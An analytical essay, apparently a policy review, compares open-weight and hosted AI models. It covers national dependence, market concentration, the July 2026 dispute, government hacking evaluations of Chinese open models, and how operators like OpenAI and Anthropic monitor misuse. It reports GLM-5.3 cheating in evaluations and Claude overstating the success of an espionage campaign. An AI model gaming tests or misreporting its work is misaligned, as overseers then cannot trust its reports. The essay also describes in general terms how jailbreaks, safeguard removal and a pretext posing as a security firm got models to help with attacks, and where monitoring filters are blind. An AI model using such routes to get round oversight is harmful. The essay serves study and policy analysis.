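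Countries face a similar problem, since a foreign company or government can cut off their access to a hosted model. Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 one day after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline under a US government restriction, and cited that event as evidence that nobody could rely on American models. The Next Web reports that Zhipu's shares rose 33%. Zhipu had a commercial interest in making this argument, but its customers had reason to take it seriously. Korinek and Vipra mention a milder case in Europe, where Google and Anthropic were late to release the first versions of their models.

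A country that has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever happens abroad. It will still need foreign chips unless it makes its own, and its model will gradually fall behind if the developer stops publishing new models. Open weights therefore protect it better against a sudden shutdown than against long-term dependence.

### Do open weights disperse power?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West doubt that openness on its own does much to disperse power. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), they accept that open models can allow some scrutiny and let other people reuse and extend them. But they argue that a few large companies still control the computing needed to build and run the models, as well as the channels through which products reach customers. Those companies can also profit from outsiders' unpaid work.

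Figures for the chip market support them. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Even if a hundred companies published competing models, nearly all of them would buy their chips from the same supplier. Distribution is becoming more concentrated as well. Gladstein reports that Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face, which makes the leading chip supplier the owner of the leading distributor of open models.

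Meta's Llama models are a good example of openness that serves a company's own position. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta makes its money from advertising, so giving the models away didn't cost it much, and that it had started too late to sell one of the best models. Llama's licence also excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which were the ones best able to challenge Meta, to keep rival social networks from benefiting. Everyone else could use the models for free, which was a real gain for them.

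The best answer to Widder, Whittaker and West is that different people can hold different kinds of power. Publishing the weights reduces the developer's power over that model, since customers can move to another host when the price rises. It does much less to spread the ability to build the next model, which still takes enormous amounts of computing. A policy to disperse power would therefore also have to deal with chips, cloud services and distribution.

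### Reaching the aims of openness by other means

Seger and colleagues ask whether people could get what they want from openness with less risk. They consider the aims of letting outsiders evaluate models, speeding up useful research, and spreading control over AI. In their 2023 paper, they argue that some very capable models will soon be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Developers might be able to release those models safely later if society becomes better at coping with the risks.

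They propose giving researchers and auditors as much access as each evaluation task requires, and they suggest secure collaborations and staged release for research. To spread control, they want more people to take part in building and governing AI, including through democratic oversight of important decisions. They concede that these methods have their own shortcomings. They also want governments to enforce safety measures through licences, fines or liability law, since companies may not adopt these methods voluntarily. Korinek co-wrote the paper, so he has worked on the dangers of both market concentration and publishing models.

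These substitutes are most convincing for scrutiny and for influence over policy. An audit can find a hidden fault, and a public body can overrule a company's decision about which uses to permit. They are much less convincing for privacy and national independence. Users with these concerns want to do without the operator altogether, so a dissident who fears that the operator will hand over a conversation gains little from a well-run audit, and a foreign government gains little from American democratic oversight.

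The substitutes also have to be maintained. Publishing weights is a single, irreversible decision, while access for auditors requires money, staff and an operator that keeps cooperating, either voluntarily or because a government compels it. A company can promise generous access while it is small and reduce it once it dominates the market.

### The dispute of July 2026

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes how these arguments became a political fight when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Around 20 July, reports appeared that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation (using one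 model's outputs to train another), which he called theft. OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* followed on 24 July. Fortune (2026) says Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition behind it. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do, signed over the following weekend. By August there were more than 200 signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

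Microsoft and the other signatories acknowledge that modified versions of open-weight models "are difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that closed models carry risks too, because attackers can break into them and relying on a few creates single points of failure. Since attackers already use advanced AI, the signatories think defenders need models of similar ability. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions", provide more computing for startups and researchers, and treat distillation as a normal technique unless somebody does it unlawfully.

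Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. One of his two main fears was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States, whether or not it published the weights. The other was that people would use models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that models wouldn't behave as their developers intend. He thought open-weight models might be riskier than hosted ones in this second respect. But he wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals, and he acknowledged that it would protect companies like his from competition.

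Instead, Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips for China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted that broad access necessarily favours defenders. A capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly from common materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories' examples come mainly from computer security, where a defender can often repair a fault within days. Both sides could be right about their own examples, so policy may need to treat hacking and biology differently.

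Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, thought Amodei's position was inconsistent. In his paraphrase, Anthropic opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants to ban the conditions that make good ones possible. He objected mainly to a crackdown on distillation. If tests catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, he argued, the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He accepted that safety testing matters, but warned that a legal requirement to test could become box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford.

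Masnick's point about distillation answers Amodei's second fear well but not his first, since testing a model before release won't stop a rival state from gaining ground. The law firm Mishcon de Reya replies that the first fear isn't really about safety. Anthropic sells its own models to the US government and defence customers, so it is arguing that some states should have powerful AI and others shouldn't. The firm concedes that this could be sound American policy, but people in other countries have less reason to accept it. Supporters of open models also told Axios that rules against distillation could restrict developers who hadn't copied anyone.

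Both camps had money at stake. Free alternatives could lower the prices Anthropic and OpenAI charge for access, while both companies prepare to sell shares to the public. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Nvidia gains from every new model that adds to demand for its chips, and cloud companies can charge for running models that others paid to train. Startups that build on open weights save money. Signing the letter required little of OpenAI and Google, because they could support it without publishing their best models.

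Chinese developers have an interest too, because publishing weights is a way to win users from American companies with stronger models. Fortune (2026) points out that Xi Jinping was also arguing for openness and against restrictions that July, which was awkward for an American coalition making a similar case. The signatories also included Mozilla and Hugging Face, which both publish widely used figures on open-weight models.

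These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show who is right. Anthropic had also supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests every six months for catastrophic risks and let the state sue companies that didn't comply. Such a law would burden Anthropic as well as its competitors, though a company of its size can afford tests more easily than a small one. Amodei's July proposal would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. This exemption addresses part of Masnick's complaint, but it wouldn't cover a small company that builds a very capable model.

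Whether mandatory testing would amount to a ban on open-weight models depends on the standard for passing. An operator can submit a hosted model with its filters switched on, while a published model would have to pass without them. Seger and colleagues recommend that risk assessments also consider what people could do to a model by fine-tuning it. If the law forbade the release of any model that became dangerous after such changes, the most capable open-weight models might all fail, at least until developers find safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Many more would pass if the standard were only how much danger a release adds to what people can already download. Amodei didn't say which standard he would choose. He wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, with China taking part, because an American law can't keep a Chinese company from putting its weights online.

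## Experiments comparing open-weight and hosted models

Researchers use "marginal risk" to mean the danger that releasing a model adds beyond what people can already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step method for assessing it. Many of them worked at universities, and a few worked at organisations that publish open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. The fake message from a bank can illustrate the steps.

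1. Name the threat, who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, a lone fraudster uses an open-weight model to write to a bank's customers.
2. Find out how much of this harm happens anyway. Fraudsters were sending fake bank emails long before they had language models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and fraud laws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models make the harm worse, given those defences.
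5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added harm, for instance by improving the filters.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six of the assessments incomplete. Four of the seven gave no evidence at step four, including Seger and colleagues' work on cyberattacks. A study of biological weapons showed that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but that information was already on the internet. An incomplete study can still be right, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, but it doesn't show by itself that publishing weights made anything worse.

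They also assessed the marginal risk in two cases themselves. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use them too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person, and many of these generators ran on a phone.

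The result at step four depends heavily on what the model is compared with. A model might offer much more than web search but almost nothing beyond last month's open-weight model. If developers always compare a new model with the latest published one, every release can look harmless while the total danger grows. Kapoor and colleagues also allow a comparison with offering the same model through an API, but the assessor then has to consider how well the API's safeguards work in practice, including when they fail. Their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it can't cover unforeseen dangers.

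The US government reached a similar view that summer. President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to report on open models, and its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, did so on 30 July. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government watch for risks but not restrict the weights of the models then available. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* also left open the option of restricting certain models later. The agency had little evidence that the models were dangerous, but it didn't claim to have shown they were safe. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), it called measuring the marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult", even with perfect predictions of how well models would perform.

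Both judgements concern the models of 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used an open model to automate the search for software flaws. Government testers now put open-weight models inside a simulated company network and record how far they get in attacking it. Most of the new evidence is about hacking, which testers can study safely on computers cut off from the internet.

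### The gap in months

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The study measured how far two open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, trail hosted models at hacking. For each one, AISI looked for a hosted model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

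The first set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what a piece of software does, or breaking an encryption scheme. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, and eight called for an expert with at least ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

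The second set used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. In one of them, "The Last Ones", the attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which puts it almost seven months behind. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking in its time.

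AISI concluded from these results that leading open-weight models trail hosted ones by 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had put the lag at 6 to 10 months. The narrowing is plausible, but the new estimate comes from only two models, and V4-Pro's result on the range implies a lag of more than seven months. The estimate therefore describes the best open-weight model better than open-weight models in general. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. When a model stalls partway through a range, AISI can't tell whether the next step was too hard or the model lost track of a long plan. However, AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models a little, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

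Open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to compare costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro at $0.28. These were probably the easier tasks, but an attacker with a cheap model can afford many more attempts at the hard ones.

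The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar lag in hacking and a longer one in general ability. It also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on hacking, but overall CAISI (2026) placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older than GLM-5.2. In May, CAISI (2026) had put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the best models overall. Both lags are longer than the two to five months in Hugging Face's survey.

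### Kimi K3 and exploit development

A lag in months doesn't show how much the best models improved during those months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, and AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

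AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July, a few days before its weights were due for release. The main test in UK AISI / CAISI (2026) was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. It gets credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker wants. Most of the following figures come from the joint report, but the hosted models' overall score comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

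| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US hosted models, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to a full takeover | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best hosted models completed it in six and seven of theirs. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone first gives it access to the network and directs it to attack.

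The results were preliminary. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability depended on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the US models' outer safeguards, which are always on for the public, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

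### GLM-5.3

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, three weeks after the Kimi K3 results. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a company blog post, Zhipu said it built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. Zhipu released the weights on 25 August.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports their figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In another test, with 100 tasks drawn from open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and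 Opus 4.6 had both scored zero on that test. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance.

One researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The research organisation Epoch AI has since used GLM-5.3 to build a similar page that works against Firefox, which gives this result some outside support.

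Anthropic's team was most worried about GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques got past the model's refusals 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk reports that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether costs about $1,200.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and gains if customers come to distrust open-weight models. The jyn.dev post *a year to fix security* mentions this motive but still agrees with the warning. Tests of GLM-5.3 by several outside groups are more useful evidence. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI had already called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI safety institute found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double that of GLM-5.2, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

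The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that in earlier tests GLM-5.2 had often got through the first stages of an attack but had never finished one. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular also caught GLM-5.3 breaking its instructions in separate evaluations. When a model cheats, its score can overstate its skill at the task, though a criminal wouldn't mind a model that breaks rules to get a result.

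### Why the results differ

In July, a joint evaluation found that Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model, scored less than half as much on ExploitBench as the best American hosted models. By September, another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had nearly equalled Mythos Preview on the same benchmark. These results can both be right, because an open-weight model can catch up with April's best hosted model and still be well behind the current one. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights about four and a half months later, which is within AISI's range of 4 to 7 months for the lag between hosted and open-weight models.

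The testers also counted successes differently, so Anthropic's 50 of 410 is not directly comparable to the joint evaluation's 20 of 41. UK AISI / CAISI counted how many of the 41 flaws led to a takeover, while Anthropic counted successful attempts, presumably out of ten for each flaw. Fifty successful attempts could mean that GLM-5.3 exploited five flaws every time, or that it exploited every flaw once or twice.

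Developers' own scores need similar care. noze reports that Zhipu adjusted each model's time limit on a related test, ExploitGym, according to how fast the model produces text. This makes the comparison of skill fairer, but the scores are a weaker guide to how long an attack would take in practice.

Training explains some of the difference between the two open-weight models. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers, as the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained plenty about programming but little about exploits. This would fit Kimi K3's results, which were much stronger in general tests than in hacking, but the results would look the same if Moonshot had done little training on exploits for other reasons. GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a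 developer can make up for a lack of such training.

Whether a hosted or an open-weight model is more useful to an attacker can depend on whether the hosted model's safeguards are on and how many malicious requests they stop. Suppose a hosted model can build a working exploit in half of its attempts, but its safeguards stop 99 out of 100 malicious requests. An attacker then succeeds 0.5% of the time. With a weaker open-weight model that has no safeguards and succeeds 12% of the time, the attacker succeeds 24 times as often. If the hosted model's safeguards stop only half of the requests, the attacker succeeds 25% of the time and does better with the hosted model.

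SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The hosted model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. But another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals on almost any subject) in the hosted models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix those weaknesses once they know of them.

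### What further training can add or restore

GLM-5.2 achieved no full takeovers on ExploitBench. About two months after its release, Zhipu had trained the same base model into a model close to Mythos Preview. A test of an open-weight model on its release day can therefore miss much of what the model could do after further training. Few outsiders have Zhipu's data, staff and computers, but some governments and companies do.

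OpenAI tried to account for this in August 2025 before it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model to make it as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text.

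The altered model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology. OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish gpt-oss.

OpenAI compared the altered model with both hosted and open-weight alternatives, which comes closer to measuring marginal risk than most earlier work did. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the "worst case" was only the worst that its researchers achieved in those two fields with 2025 training methods.

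A developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Refusal training usually only teaches a model to withhold what it knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of several models with 6.9 billion weights, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as models with the usual safeguards could withstand. The filtering did not visibly harm unrelated abilities.

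The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for instance by connecting them to a search engine. They were also tiny by current standards, since Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights. A larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from what remains, and experiments on small models can't settle whether it would.

Filtering also looks much harder for hacking than for biology. A developer can remove papers about dangerous pathogens and still have a good general assistant, but writing exploits draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Zhipu titled its announcement "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". Moonshot took a different approach with K3.1 Pro and reduced the model's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights. How much this protects depends on how much further training would restore the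 ability.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2025) lists sixteen unsolved problems concerning training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment, and monitoring what happens to models after release. Researchers don't yet have a reliable way to make a published model resist everyone who might alter it, or to estimate how dangerous a determined person could make it. AISI writes that no current approach guarantees safety but expects that several together could reduce the risk considerably.

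### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Relying on a few hosted models can also cause harm that researchers can measure. For example, one model can misjudge the same job applicant at every employer that uses it. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers suspected such shared failures. They thought open models might reduce these failures because people can customise the models more, making them more varied.

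In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how varied models are by comparing the errors of more than 350 of them, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one of the leaderboards, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Some of the agreement may be harmless, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and good models will be marked wrong together wherever the answer key is mistaken.

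Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, made more similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Suppose two employers use different models, and each model wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 good applicants. If the errors are independent, only one applicant in 100 is wrongly rejected by both employers. If the employers use the same model, ten are. If the second model rejects half of the people the first wrongly rejected, five are rejected by both. Using two models then prevents five double rejections per 100 good applicants, compared with nine if the errors were independent.

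The finding strengthens the objection to relying on one operator but weakens the assumption that three or ten operators would solve the problem. It also makes it less safe to use one company's model to check another's, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, because the checker may miss mistakes it would make itself. Open weights don't guarantee variety either. The many models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family may share faults inherited from the original. Kapoor and colleagues hoped that fine-tuning for local needs would make errors much more varied, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

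### From test results to harm

The hacking tests leave out most of what protects a real company. "The Last Ones" has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure it can be completed. The model also starts inside the network, while a real attacker first has to break in. ExploitBench gives the model a flaw that somebody has already found.

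Even a finished exploit doesn't cause harm by itself, as Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, points out in a discussion of the Epoch AI test. Epoch AI's page could take files from people who visited it with Firefox, but a criminal would still have to attract those visitors, find something worth stealing and get away with it. In biology, an attacker may have even more left to do. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that access to information was the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, and a test of a model's knowledge can't show whether its user would succeed in a laboratory.

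Tests of attacks also leave out how defenders use the same capabilities. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems, and organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Kapoor and colleagues had rated the marginal risk of automated vulnerability discovery as low partly because they assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By AISI's measurements, that advantage now lasts 4 to 7 months. Whether this is long enough depends on how quickly organisations install patches, which model tests cannot measure.

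More than a month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3, Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. A wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks followed. On 30 October 2026, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might have been the wrong word. By itself, neither a quiet September nor a bad October is much evidence about the effects of GLM-5.3. Attackers can use hosted models too, and many of the newly reported flaws came to light because defenders were looking for them. To blame an attack on the release of GLM-5.3, an investigator would have to show that the attackers used it and couldn't have managed with something else.

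## What operators' own records show

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish some of what they find in their records of customers' requests. These publications are the most direct evidence of how well operators track harm, but in them the companies are describing their own performance.

### How an operator studies use

People send the large operators millions of messages a day, more than any staff could read. Many are private, and some are distressing. So operators rely on automated filters to flag accounts, which investigators then examine. OpenAI (2025) writes that it concentrates on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges with a model.

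OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a group that used ChatGPT to write social media posts for invented people. The same accounts asked for code to automate logins on several platforms and for help polishing work reports that described how the group tried to keep its activity secret. The work reports are stronger evidence of deception than the login code, because many honest marketing firms also automate their logins.

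Filters and investigators mostly find what someone has already thought to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-step system that Anthropic built to find unanticipated patterns without having staff read the conversations.

1. A model describes each conversation briefly, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
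3. A model looks at samples from each group and writes a title and a summary.
4. The system arranges thousands of groups under broader headings, which analysts can browse on a map.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Clio may do somewhat worse on real conversations, which change topic more than artificial ones.

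Anthropic tells the models to leave out private details when they describe conversations and when they summarise groups of them. It also discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and a model deletes summaries that still identify somebody. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information remained after the final step. Tamkin and colleagues rely on such tests because it is hard to prove mathematically how much a written summary can reveal. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how somebody might extract private information from these summaries despite the safeguards.

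When Anthropic uses Clio to catch abusers, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. It has to do this to ban anyone. The privacy protections therefore cover Clio's general statistics about how people use Claude, but not enforcement, which is the use a dissident would worry about.

In one enforcement case, Clio found that many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them. Anthropic also caught accounts reselling access to Claude. These cases support the argument that an operator with many customers can notice abuse that doesn't show up in any one request. They don't show how much of this abuse a smaller operator would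 have missed.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its filters. A Claude model rated how worrying each conversation was, and Tamkin and colleagues compared these ratings with the filters' decisions, group by group. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the filters flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and they often missed explicit text when someone asked Claude to translate it. They also flagged harmless résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Claude may have refused many of the requests that the filters missed, so these figures don't measure how much harmful material people obtained. The comparison can't reveal abuse that both the filters and the rating model miss.

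Clio has some larger blind spots. It groups similar conversations, so it isn't useful for finding a single extreme case. It can't show what a person did after a conversation. The published results leave out business and API customers. Anthropic runs safety checks on some API traffic, but it excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain. Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. It is also hard to tell from these reports what happens after a conversation.

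### Influence campaigns

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two propaganda campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. One group worked from Russia and aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It ran a research organisation called the Social Research Center through an invented woman, Mia Clark. The centre's employees in Latin America produced most of its research themselves and apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

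Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes another of the group's efforts, a fake recording from May in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim. OpenAI rated the campaign 5 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, the highest rating it has given so far.

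The group mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to its superiors. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI usually did not see the group using its models to create campaign material. The reports included details that a journalist could hardly have obtained, such as discussions of wages and of whom to hire or fire. But the group also took credit for events it had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to check its claims against outside evidence. The group said it had posed as education officials in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI confirmed that matching stories had appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press.

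OpenAI couldn't establish who employed the group. Its members often asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenaries. They had also claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). They may have worked for Politology, or they may have been exaggerating again.

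The other group worked from Iran and used seven fake journalists to offer editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The group's social media comments got little attention. It appeared to be a commercial firm working for a client, but OpenAI couldn't identify the firm.

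At least one of the Russian group's false stories was circulating by March 2026, seven months before OpenAI's report. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) dates the earliest Iranian article to July 2025 and the latest to October 2026, a span of about 15 months. These dates give only a rough idea of how long OpenAI took to notice, because the groups may have started publishing before they started using ChatGPT, and an operator may watch an account for a while before banning it. Both groups used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and the Russian group gained access even though OpenAI doesn't allow it from Russia.

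### Espionage and copied models

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into computer systems. They persuaded Claude to help by pretending to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms and government bodies. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible and estimated that Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation.

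Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its account in November. It isn't publicly clear how long the hackers had been at work by then. Anthropic could read their instructions to Claude, but it couldn't see what they did with other tools or what became of the stolen data. Its estimate of Claude's share of the work is therefore least certain about what people did outside Claude. Claude sometimes overstated its success, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work. Investigators had to check such claims in the logs, as they did with the Russian group's reports to its superiors.

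In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A busy programmer could easily reach the average of about 670 exchanges per account, so Anthropic must have identified the accounts by something they had in common. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and says that the companies bought access through commercial proxy services.

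Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but the totals don't show how long any of the three campaigns had gone on, and Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the answers afterwards. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges don't show how much of Kimi's ability came from Claude, because that depends on what else Moonshot used and how it trained the model. Anthropic also had a direct interest in the case, since the copying helped its competitors. This doesn't make the accusation false, but it may help explain why Anthropic counted the accounts and exchanges so thoroughly. It has less reason to count other harms, such as a customer's software treating job applicants unfairly.

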